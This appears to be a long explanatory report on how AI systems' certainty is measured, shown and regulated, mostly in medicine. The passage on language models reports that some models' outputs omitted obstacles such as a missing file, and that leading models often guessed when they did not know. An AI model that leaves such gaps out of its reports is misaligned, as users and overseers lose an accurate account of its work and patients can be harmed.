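The survey also described a nurse technician who examines a patient for carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist. With the help of an AI system as accurate as a physician, the technician decides that the patient does not need to see a specialist. More than 20% of the physicians surveyed said they would not trust this decision as much as their own, and another 20% were unsure. Some doubt remained even though the survey clearly stated the AI's accuracy. But only 22 physicians took part, and some may have objected to a technician making the decision rather than to the AI.

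### Which explanations depend on missing certainty?

Distrust of how a company handles data and irritation at redundant alerts are alternative explanations to missing certainty, because both would remain even if every output came with a well-calibrated probability. The fear of looking dependent on AI would also remain, at least in part, since workers in Almog's study expected a penalty for switching even when the AI was right. But the reputational risk of being wrong grows with the chance of an error, which a calibrated probability would disclose.

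Poor accuracy alone can also cause hesitation, but missing information affects whether that hesitation is justified. A nurse who has learned to ignore an inaccurate sepsis model may keep ignoring a better replacement if nobody tells her what has changed.

Liability can make professionals hesitate to rely on AI when its certainty is not disclosed. Suppose relying on an output without checking it saves a doctor effort worth 1 point, and a mistake that leads to a lawsuit loses the doctor 40 points. If 3% of outputs lead to such a mistake and the doctor cannot tell which outputs are riskier, the expected loss is 1.2 points per output. That exceeds the 1 point saved, so a doctor who considers only these personal gains and losses should not rely on any output without checking it.

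Now suppose that the risk is 1% for nine outputs in ten and 21% for the other one, which still averages 3%. If the system showed which was which, the doctor could rely on the nine safer outputs, at an expected loss of 0.4 points each, and check the risky one. If the doctor were not liable for mistakes, the doctor would rely on all ten with or without that information. The doctor rejects the whole system because of both liability and the missing information, so removing the liability or supplying the information would be enough to change that.

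The effect is stronger for doctors who dislike unknown odds. If they know only that the average risk is between 1% and 10%, they may plan for an expected loss of 4 points instead of 1.2. Bankers who are held responsible for a loan system's decisions would gain less from a confidence figure, because they still could not reverse a doubtful refusal.

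## How can an AI system's certainty and limits be measured and disclosed?

To show users which outputs are safe to rely on and which need checking, developers have to convert a model's internal scores into probabilities and compare these with known results. The available methods work best on cases like those the developer tested and are least dependable for unfamiliar patients and hidden subgroups, where a warning would be most useful. No major US or EU rule clearly requires disclosure of how certain a system's output is for an individual case.

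### Turning scores into probabilities

A classifier, software that chooses among fixed answers, first gives each possible answer a raw score. A formula called softmax converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for answer i, and T, the "temperature", is normally 1. If a lung tool scores "nodule" at 3 and "no nodule" at 1, the formula gives "nodule" 88%. The formula does not ensure that 88% of spots with these scores are nodules, even though the figure looks like a probability.

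To find out, a developer runs the model on cases with known answers that it did not learn from. The developer then groups outputs with similar confidence and counts how many were right. Here is an invented test with 100 outputs:

| Average stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| **80%** | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
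| **96%** | 50 | 44 | 88% | 8 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success_b − confidence_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. The table gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 points.

Small samples make this figure unreliable. If the tool's true success rate in the 60% group were exactly 60%, it could still easily get 11 out of 20 right. Errors can also cancel out within a group. The 80% group might contain 15 clear scans with a success rate near 90% and 15 blurred ones with a rate near 50%, and the table would look the same.

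Calibration error also cannot distinguish an informative tool from one that attaches the same probability to every output. The tool in the earlier example, which is right 95% of the time and attaches 95% to every output, has a calibration error of zero. So does a more informative tool that attaches 100% to nine outputs in ten, which are always right, and 50% to the rest, half of which are right. The Brier score does distinguish them. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and the first tool scores 0.0475 while the second scores 0.025.

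All these measures depend on knowing the right answers. İlgen and colleagues point out that cancer genomics databases can classify the same mutation differently because studies conflict or laboratory evidence is incomplete. A model could therefore be well calibrated against one database and poorly against another. Under the field's guidelines, a computer prediction counts only as supporting evidence, while strong functional evidence requires a validated experiment, so a doctor should not treat a "95%" beside a mutation as a laboratory result.

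### Correcting overconfidence

The tool in the table is overconfident in every group. Temperature scaling corrects this by raising the temperature, T, in the softmax formula, which pulls the probabilities closer together. With T at 2, the 88% for "nodule" becomes 73%. The developer tries different temperatures on cases with known answers and keeps the one that makes the known answers most probable overall. The highest-scoring answer stays the same in every case, so the number of mistakes doesn't change, but the confidence shown with them is lower.

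Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every case, so it can't fully correct a model whose calibration varies between types of cases. Suppose a model is well calibrated on thin-slice CT scans but 20 percentage points too confident on thick-slice ones. A temperature fitted to both types together would make it underconfident on the thin-slice scans and leave it overconfident on the thick-slice ones.

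Developers can also train several models, each from a different random starting point, and compare their answers. Such a group is an ensemble, and its average is often better calibrated than a single model's estimate. Disagreement among its members, as in the earlier example of ten versions of a model, suggests missing knowledge. The Danish mental health tool used a cheaper version of this idea with a single network. These invented estimates show what an ensemble can reveal and what it can miss:

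| Scan | Five models' estimates of disease | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **Sick adult, similar to the training cases** | 90%, 91%, 92%, 93%, 94% | 92% |
| **Child, when all training cases were adults** | 20%, 40%, 70%, 85%, 95% | 62% |
| **Collapsed lung without a chest drain** | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% | 6% |

The spread in the five models' predictions for the child is a useful warning. But for the collapsed lung, all five make the same wrong prediction, because they were trained on the same images and have the same weakness.

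### Lists of answers with a known error rate

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers, and the developer chooses in advance how often the list should contain the right one. For a 10% error target, the method works as follows:

1. The developer takes 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on.
2. For each patient, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means the model rated the correct diagnosis as unlikely.
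3. The developer sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the error target. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, the system calculates the same score for every possible diagnosis and lists those at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%:

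| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot | Asthma | Diagnoses listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient A** | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% | Pneumonia |
| **Patient B** | 55% | 35% | 6% | 4% | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| **Patient C** | 30% | 27% | 23% | 20% | All four |

The 90% comes from ranking the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis among the other 99 scores. If the new patient comes from the same population, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, and whenever it does, the correct diagnosis is on the list. This works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A poor model produces longer lists, but a list of all four diagnoses at least makes the model's uncertainty obvious.

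However, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Suppose 80% of patients are straightforward and their lists contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, while the other 20% have unusual symptoms and their lists contain it only 70% of the time. The average is the guaranteed 90%, but lists for patients with unusual symptoms miss the right diagnosis 30% of the time, three times the 10% the guarantee implies. A list with a single diagnosis may also be right less than 90% of the time, because the guarantee is an average over lists of all lengths.

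It also fails when the population changes. If half the patients at another hospital have unusual symptoms, the success rate there falls to 82.5%, although the screen looks the same. The second hospital could calculate a new cutoff from its own patients, or a separate one for each type of patient that staff can recognise and for which they have enough known diagnoses. By chance, a cutoff based on 99 cases can easily produce a true success rate 3 points above or below the target.

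The same method gives ranges for forecasts. Suppose a shop's software has made 99 forecasts of coat sales, and the 90th smallest error was 31 coats. If the next forecast is 140 coats, its range would be 109 to 171. If a competitor opens next door, past errors no longer show how large the next one is likely to be, and the range may be far too narrow.

### Unfamiliar cases and refusals to answer

Software can try to detect when a new case falls outside the range of cases it was trained on. The simplest check is a fixed rule. A scan file normally records slice thickness, so the radiologist who wanted a warning about thick slices could get one from such a rule. More general detectors measure how different a new image is from the training images and flag it if the difference exceeds a limit. If the developer sets the limit so that 5% of ordinary scans exceed it, a department that reads 1,000 ordinary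 scans a week will get about 50 false warnings.

A system can also abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is too low. In the calibration table above, the tool was right on 76 of 100 outputs. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 90%, it would answer 50 cases and get 44 right, a success rate of 88%. People would then have to decide the other 50 cases without it, and they may find those cases difficult too.

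The highest chance of error at which a tool should still answer depends on the stakes, and applying that limit depends on the tool's calibration. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as having a person read the scan, the tool should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%. Suppose it claims a 4% chance of error for its most confident outputs, but 12% of them are wrong. It would answer those cases, at an average loss of 2.4 times the cost of a human reading. An overconfident tool abstains too rarely, and users can't tell from the screen that this is happening.

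Neither method catches every kind of case the model gets wrong. The data included patients with collapsed lungs and no drains, but fewer of them than patients with drains, so a detector for unusual images would not flag them. If the model confidently reports that such a patient has no collapsed lung, an abstention rule would not withhold the answer either. Even in the calibration table, the tool made six of its 24 mistakes with about 96% confidence.

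Hospitals can look for confident mistakes by having specialists recheck a random sample of confident outputs. If they recheck 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% sure that the error rate among confident outputs is below about 1%. But if a subgroup makes up 5% of patients, the sample will contain only about 15 of them. Finding no mistakes in 15 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%, so the overall result can't rule out a much higher error rate in a small group.

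### How certain is a language model?

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three ways to estimate a language model's confidence: asking the model how confident it is, measuring how much its repeated answers agree, or using the probabilities of the words it generates.

The user or developer can ask the model to state its confidence in an answer as a number from 0 to 100%. This works with any chatbot, and the figure is easy to read, but the figures tend to be too high. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first can make them more accurate, according to work that Villavicencio and colleagues cite. Developers can test the figures with the same table they would use for a classifier, if they have enough questions with known answers.

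**Agreement between answers.** The developer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and counts how many replies have the same meaning. Suppose a doctor's question about a dose produces "5 mg" seven times, "10 mg" twice and "2.5 mg" once. The 70% agreement is a reason to look up the dose. The software has to compare meanings, because "twice a day" and "every 12 hours" are the same instruction. Ten replies need about ten times as much computing as one. If the model learned an outdated guideline, it may give the same wrong dose all ten times.

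**Token probabilities.** A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each. Villavicencio and colleagues combined the tokens in a word as follows:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

The probabilities a language model assigns to its tokens can be used to estimate its uncertainty about a word. If a drug's name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their geometric mean is 0.71, which gives an uncertainty of 29%. The screen can then shade doubtful words in red. But a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the sentence differently. "Take" might get a low probability because "use" would fit just as well, while a wrong dose later in the sentence might get a high one.

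These methods can also apply to separate parts of an answer, which helps when a paragraph names the right drug but the wrong dose. In one of the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues built, the model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, each with its own uncertainty. If the model's estimates were sound, a doctor could see that the choice of drug was well supported and the dose was not.

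The study tested three ways of displaying an AI's confidence, using eight difficult medical questions and answers from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Four answers were right and four were wrong. One display gave a confidence figure for the whole answer, one gave a figure for each step of the argument, and one shaded individual words. The researchers checked every case by hand for obvious contradictions, such as low uncertainty for the whole answer but high uncertainty for every step. They did not select cases with good confidence figures, because current methods often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong. None of the displays reliably made the 192 participants more accurate. The study measured how people used the figures, not calibration, which would require far more than eight questions.

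Some newer tests measure whether models decline to answer when they don't know. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks factual questions and takes those that a model fails to answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of these on which the model guessed. The firm published the following rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026):

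| Model | Month | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort)** | November | 59% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort)** | October | 50% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort)** | October | 11% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | October | 4% |

Leading models evidently differ greatly in their willingness to abstain. The rate does not measure calibration, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. A model that marked each guess "30% sure" and was right on 30% of them would be well calibrated, but its wrong guesses would still count against it.

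The rate also doesn't show how many wrong answers a user will see, because that depends on how many questions the model answers correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 59% of the rest incorrectly. Another answers 50 correctly and 11% of the rest incorrectly. Each gives about six wrong answers, but the second leaves 44 questions unanswered.

When a language model carries out a task on its own, the user also needs to know what it failed to do. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the output of these models omitted obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than that of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the problem. If a model summarises a patient's history without being able to open the allergy record, every sentence in the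 summary could be correct and deserve high confidence, yet a doctor who assumed it was complete might prescribe the wrong drug. A separate log of which files the software opened would reveal the gap even if the summary omitted it.

### Labels for a whole system

Disclosure about an AI system as a whole usually takes the form of a document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a short standard record to accompany a trained model. It covers the model's intended use, training and test data, performance and known limits, with results reported separately for different groups of people and different conditions.

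Sendak, Gao and colleagues adapted the idea for hospitals in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020). Their "model facts" label is a one-page summary for clinicians, similar to a medicine label. It covers what the model predicts, for which patients and from what data, how well it performed, how to use it and when not to use it. A doctor is more likely to use this page than a technical report.

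Model cards often leave out what a clinician should do with the output, since many of their readers are developers. The model facts label adds directions and warnings but has less room for results by subgroup. Neither can list a weakness that nobody has found, and both go out of date when the model or the patient population changes. Users also have to apply general warnings to each case themselves. For example, a label may warn against using a tool on thickly sliced scans, but the radiologist has to remember the warning and notice the slice thickness of each scan.

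Patients may want different information. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 participants prototype labels for heart-care AI. The participants wanted more detail about the technology and signs of outside approval, such as its regulatory status. Approval is easy to understand, but it does not show how well the tool works for a particular kind of patient.

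A label based on tests before purchase needs follow-up checks. WISeR, a US pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after human clinical review, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). Some of those may have been unclear cases that the software was right to leave to a person, so this is not an error rate. But a buyer would learn more from these figures than from a general statement that humans review the system's decisions. These figures are public only because a campaign group obtained the documents through a lawsuit.

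### What the rules require

In early December 2026, the main US and EU rules focus on how a system works in general.

| Rule | Status | General performance and limits | Certainty of one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US source attributes for health-record software** | End on 28 December 2026 | Required, with some gaps allowed | Not required |
| **FDA guidance on clinical decision support** | Revised in January 2026 | Summary of how the software reaches its recommendations | Asks for relevant facts and unknowns about the patient, but not a probability |
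| **EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14** | Delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 | Required for high-risk systems | Not explicitly required |

#### US health-record software

The most detailed of these requirements is about to end. Since January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has required the electronic health-record software it certifies to provide 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool included. HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023) explains that the rule's definition of predictive tools ranged from simple risk calculators to sepsis models and language models, whatever their level of risk.

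ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists 31 items of information about a tool, including who funded it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, its known risks and its performance in tests. All of them describe the tool as a whole. One requires the developer to disclose what kind of output the tool produces, such as a prediction or a recommendation, but none covers how certain the tool is about a particular patient.

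The rule has other gaps. Developers can mark some items as unavailable, including tests on outside data and performance on the hospital's own patients. The clinicians interviewed in Jordan wanted the second kind of evidence most. Developers also don't have to supply the information for tools that a hospital built itself or bought from another company. Hospitals can restrict access to selected users, so a nurse who receives an alert may be unable to open the information behind it.

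ONC first proposed removing these requirements in a plan to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule, known as HTI-5, cuts only 14 criteria and revises seven. It still removes the AI requirements. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or meet the rule's risk-management requirements. The US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the rule was published on 28 October 2026 and that most of it takes effect on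 28 December.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the main readers of the information were hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety, not bedside clinicians.

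A purchasing committee might read such a document once before choosing a tool, so low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the document isn't useful. Low use is better evidence that the document cannot replace a warning about the current patient. Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but small hospitals may have less power to insist on them.

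#### FDA guidance

The FDA regulates some decision-support software as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. One, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, is that the software must not process medical images or certain signals, so a tool that circles nodules on CT scans is not exempt. Another is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

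The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* describes a softer approach to transparency, in which a summary of the software's general method is enough if the intended user can understand the basis of the recommendation. The FDA will also tolerate software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that many existing policies remain and does not consider the revision fundamental.

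The guidance comes closer to case-level disclosure than the source attributes do. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says that the software should provide relevant information about the patient and other knowns and unknowns. For example, it might point out a missing kidney test. This would help a doctor judge the recommendation, but it does not give a calibrated probability that the recommendation is right. The guidance describes how software can stay outside device regulation, so it does not impose a general duty to disclose uncertainty. Software that counts as a device has to meet the FDA's device rules instead. For detection software like the lung tool, the FDA guidance described earlier concentrates on test results across groups of patients and images.

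#### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for the organisation that uses them, such as a bank or hospital. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against automation bias and override it.

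Neither article explicitly requires a confidence figure for each output. A developer could argue that good instructions and training are enough for people to interpret the output. A regulator could reply that nobody can properly interpret a loan refusal without knowing whether the applicant narrowly failed. Technical standards may eventually settle the question. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the requirements were postponed partly because those standards were not ready in time.

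Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation postponing the requirements came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, which include medical devices under the original Act. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness would therefore have to comply about eight months before an AI system built into a medical scanner.

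## Does showing certainty improve professionals' decisions?

Showing how certain an AI system is can change how professionals feel about its advice and their own decisions, but the main experiments with nurses, radiologists and other clinicians have not found that it makes those decisions more accurate on average. Some participants misread the display, while others combined the figures badly with what they already knew.

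Showing how certain an AI system is can affect four outcomes: trust in the system, reliance on its output, confidence in one's own decision, and accuracy. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a radiologist who sees "60% certain" beside a circled area on a lung scan may trust the tool more because it shows its uncertainty, follow it less often, and feel less sure of the diagnosis, yet make as many mistakes as before.

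*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration...* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). According to this summary, seeing the model's confidence helped people match their trust to its performance, but this was not enough to improve their decisions. People also needed knowledge of their own that could make up for the model's errors. Professionals often have such knowledge, so they might gain more from seeing an AI system's confidence.

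### Forecast ranges for ward managers

Rollwagen and colleagues tested their nurse-scheduling prototype with 16 hospital staff, of whom 12 were ward managers or assistant ward managers and four were registered nurses. The prototype forecasts patients' care needs and unplanned staff absences for the next 30 days. Everyone used three versions:

- The first showed each forecast as a plain line.
- The second added a shaded 95% range, with a note explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.
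- The third also compared last month's forecasts with what had actually happened.

With each version, participants picked the days that needed a staffing change, the days with the lowest care demand and the days with the most absences. When the display included ranges, they also picked the days with the most or least certain forecasts. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of chosen days that were correct with the share of correct days that were chosen. For example, if three days are correct and a participant picks one of them and one wrong day, the score is 0.4 out of 1.

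| | Line only | With ranges | With ranges and past performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7)** | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| **Trust in the system (questionnaire score)** | 4.97 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| **Reading the forecasts (average F1)** | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| **Finding the most certain care-demand forecasts (F1)** | Not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| **Finding the least certain absence forecasts (F1)** | Not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |

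Participants read the forecasts fairly well but often misread the ranges. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. This is a serious mistake, because a forecast of 9 to 10 nurses is higher than one of 4 to 8 but also much more certain. The explanatory note did not prevent this mistake. One participant asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?"

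Some people who broadly understood the ranges didn't know how to use them. One experienced planner saw little value in being told that the program's output was uncertain, but said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule spare staff. Another participant thought the display would be most useful to people new to the job.

The effect of adding past performance is unclear. Confidence rose from 3.94 to 4.44, but the increase was not statistically significant and may have come from practice, since everyone saw this version last. One participant reported feeling a little more confident by the third attempt.

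### Was the lower confidence a harm or a correction?

The managers' confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94, a statistically significant drop. This would be helpful if they had been too sure of the forecasts, but harmful if it made them doubt sound decisions.

Suppose a manager feels 85% sure about every shift, but the manager's decisions are right for 90% of shifts with reliable forecasts and 50% of those with unreliable ones. If three shifts in ten have unreliable forecasts, the manager's average confidence should be 78%. A good display would raise the manager's confidence slightly for the seven shifts with reliable forecasts and lower it sharply for the other three. A bad display might lower it to 78% for all ten, which gives the right average but still doesn't help the manager see which shifts need a spare nurse.

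Rollwagen and colleagues asked for one confidence rating per version, so their results cannot distinguish these cases. The width of the hand-drawn bands also did not measure the forecasts' real errors. Since many participants misread the bands, confusion probably caused at least some of their loss of confidence.

The study also does not show whether the ranges made staffing decisions better or worse. Participants were very good at finding the days that needed action, but the software had already highlighted those days. To find out whether they would have scheduled the right number of nurses, researchers would have to compare the participants' plans with what happened on the ward.

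In another part of the study, participants reviewed six suggested changes to a rota, and those who felt less confident in their decisions accepted more of the changes. Showing ranges could therefore make managers less confident and more likely to follow the software's suggestions, even though the ranges are meant to warn them about uncertainty. This is only a possibility, because the pattern comes from comparing 16 people and not from changing anyone's confidence.

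The same part of the study tested the effect of showing reasons instead of certainty. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with short reasons and 4.44 without them, although many said they liked the reasons. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan when reasons were present (a median of 63.5%, compared with 71.2%), so the reasons may have partly replaced their own checks.

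### Confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis

In an experiment by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025), clinicians became more cautious when an AI system's confidence was low. The 28 participants all worked in the US. About 60% were radiologists, 18% were oncologists and the rest had other roles in breast cancer care.

The participants classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, with ten images at each stage. They first worked alone, then saw the AI system's suggested diagnosis, and then also saw the probability it gave to each diagnosis. Later stages added the tumour's location and showed how certain the system was about each part of it. The system's overall accuracy was 81%, and the researchers counted a top probability of 90% or more as high confidence.

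The table shows how responses to suggestions with a confidence figure differed from responses to suggestions without one.

| | Low AI confidence | High AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust (rating points)** | 0.16 lower | 0.10 higher (not significant) |
| **Agreement (rating points)** | 0.19 lower | 0.11 higher (not significant) |
| **Time per diagnosis** | Longer | No significant difference |
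| **Accuracy (percentage points)** | 8.7 lower (not significant) | 1.5 lower |

Taking longer over a doubtful suggestion is sensible, but it did not make diagnoses more accurate in this study. According to the paper's abstract, high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the increase was small and could easily be due to chance.

The accuracy results are hard to interpret. Rezaeian and colleagues think clinicians relied too much on high-confidence suggestions, which would explain the small drop in accuracy. However, it is odd that a drop of 1.5 points is statistically significant when a drop of 8.7 points is far from significant. The figures would make more sense if the two significance values had been swapped. The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers counted the AI system's suggestion as the clinician's diagnosis whenever the clinician's agreement rating was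 above neutral.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of displaying confidence. Images with low confidence scores were probably harder to classify, so clinicians might have hesitated over them even without seeing the scores. Everyone saw the suggestions without scores first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. A better test would give the same images to two groups of clinicians and show the scores to only one group.

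Clinicians reported no significant increase in mental demand or stress when the researchers added probabilities to the suggestions. Their stress rose significantly at the next stage, when the display also showed the tumour's location.

### Radiologists who saw AI probabilities

Professionals can use an AI system's probabilities badly even when they know how well it performs. This is the main finding of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 227 radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 were staff at a Vietnamese hospital group.

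The radiologists assessed chest x-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw each x-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI system's probability for each condition, or both. Before starting, they read about the system's performance and looked at its output for 50 example patients, so they had information about the system overall as well as its probabilities for individual cases.

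For each condition, the participants estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participants, with an AUC of 0.85. Optimally combining its estimates with a radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

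When the radiologists saw the AI system's probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the system's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy stayed about the same and they took about 4% longer. The patient's clinical history was more useful, bringing their estimates 4.0% closer to the standard.

The average combined gains and losses. The probabilities helped when the AI system was confident that a condition was absent, but hurt when its estimate was in the middle of the scale. They also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but reduced accuracy among those who were already confident that a condition was absent.

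A perfectly rational person would ignore unhelpful information, so in theory extra information should never make decisions worse on average. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that explain the result. Radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated those estimates as independent of their own, although both were based on the same x-ray. The shop manager in the earlier example faced the same problem when the two sales forecasts shared errors.

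The researchers describe how people update their estimates with this equation:

log odds after seeing AI = b × (evidence from AI) + d × (log odds before seeing AI)

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Someone who combines the information correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the evidence that the AI system adds to what they already know. For the radiologists, d was close to 1 but b was smaller.

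Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, recognises it as part of a rib and puts the chance of disease at 5%. The AI system responds to the same shadow and puts the chance at 40%. For someone who has not seen the x-ray, the AI's estimate raises the odds of disease sixfold, from 1:9 to 6:9.

| How the radiologist treats the AI system's 40% | Final estimate |
|---|---|
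| **As independent evidence with full weight (b = 1)** | 24% |
| **As independent evidence with half weight (b = 0.5)** | 11% |
| **As a response to a shadow already explained** | 5% |

If the shadow is part of a rib, the right answer is still 5%. The radiologist who settles on 11% has moved too far, despite giving the AI system only half its usual weight. The system can make decisions worse when radiologists count the same evidence twice, whereas underweighting alone would only make it less helpful.

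The experiment compared AI probabilities with no AI at all, so it can't show whether probabilities are better than unexplained marks like those at Urbanside. It does show that giving professionals a figure for each case and facts about the system's overall performance is not always enough to improve their decisions. (The finding by Yu, Moehring and colleagues that experience did not predict who benefited from AI comes from the same data, so it is not separate evidence.)

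### Should certainty decide who handles a case?

An AI system's certainty may be more useful for deciding who handles a case than for showing to the professional. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate whether each case should go to the AI system alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the system's estimate. They took into account both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases were best handled by the AI system alone or a radiologist alone.

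This result depends on the mistakes that radiologists currently make. If they correctly combined the AI system's estimate with their own information, it would be best to show them the estimate in many more cases. Training might therefore change the result, for instance by teaching radiologists to ask whether the estimate could reflect anything they had not already considered.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the information in probabilities and people's use of it in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 100 participants difficult visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to work out. The AI system was right on 60% of the puzzles.

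People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while those who saw the AI system's answer and its probabilities solved 60.5%. The probabilities gave no statistically significant advantage over seeing only the answer. But when the researchers applied a rule to the same people's responses, accuracy rose to 69.5%. The rule accepted the AI system's answer if its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer.

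The probabilities evidently contained useful information that the participants missed. However, the researchers worked out the rule after the experiment and did not test it on a new group. Professionals may also object to a rule that makes decisions they remain responsible for, as the bankers in the earlier interviews did.

### Experiments with members of the public

Experiments with the public can separately test features of a display, such as its level of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues measured all four outcomes in their study of medical questions. They excluded people with medical jobs and assigned 48 participants to each of four displays.

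| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5)** | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| **Agreed with the AI** | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| **Confidence in own answer (1 to 5)** | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| **Own answer correct** | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words significantly increased agreement with the AI. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer or for each step made people significantly less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or confidence in the AI.

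More agreement did not improve accuracy because the AI was wrong on half the questions. If people accept its right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, the gains and losses cancel out. The same display might look beneficial in a test with a more accurate AI, even if it did not help people spot mistakes.

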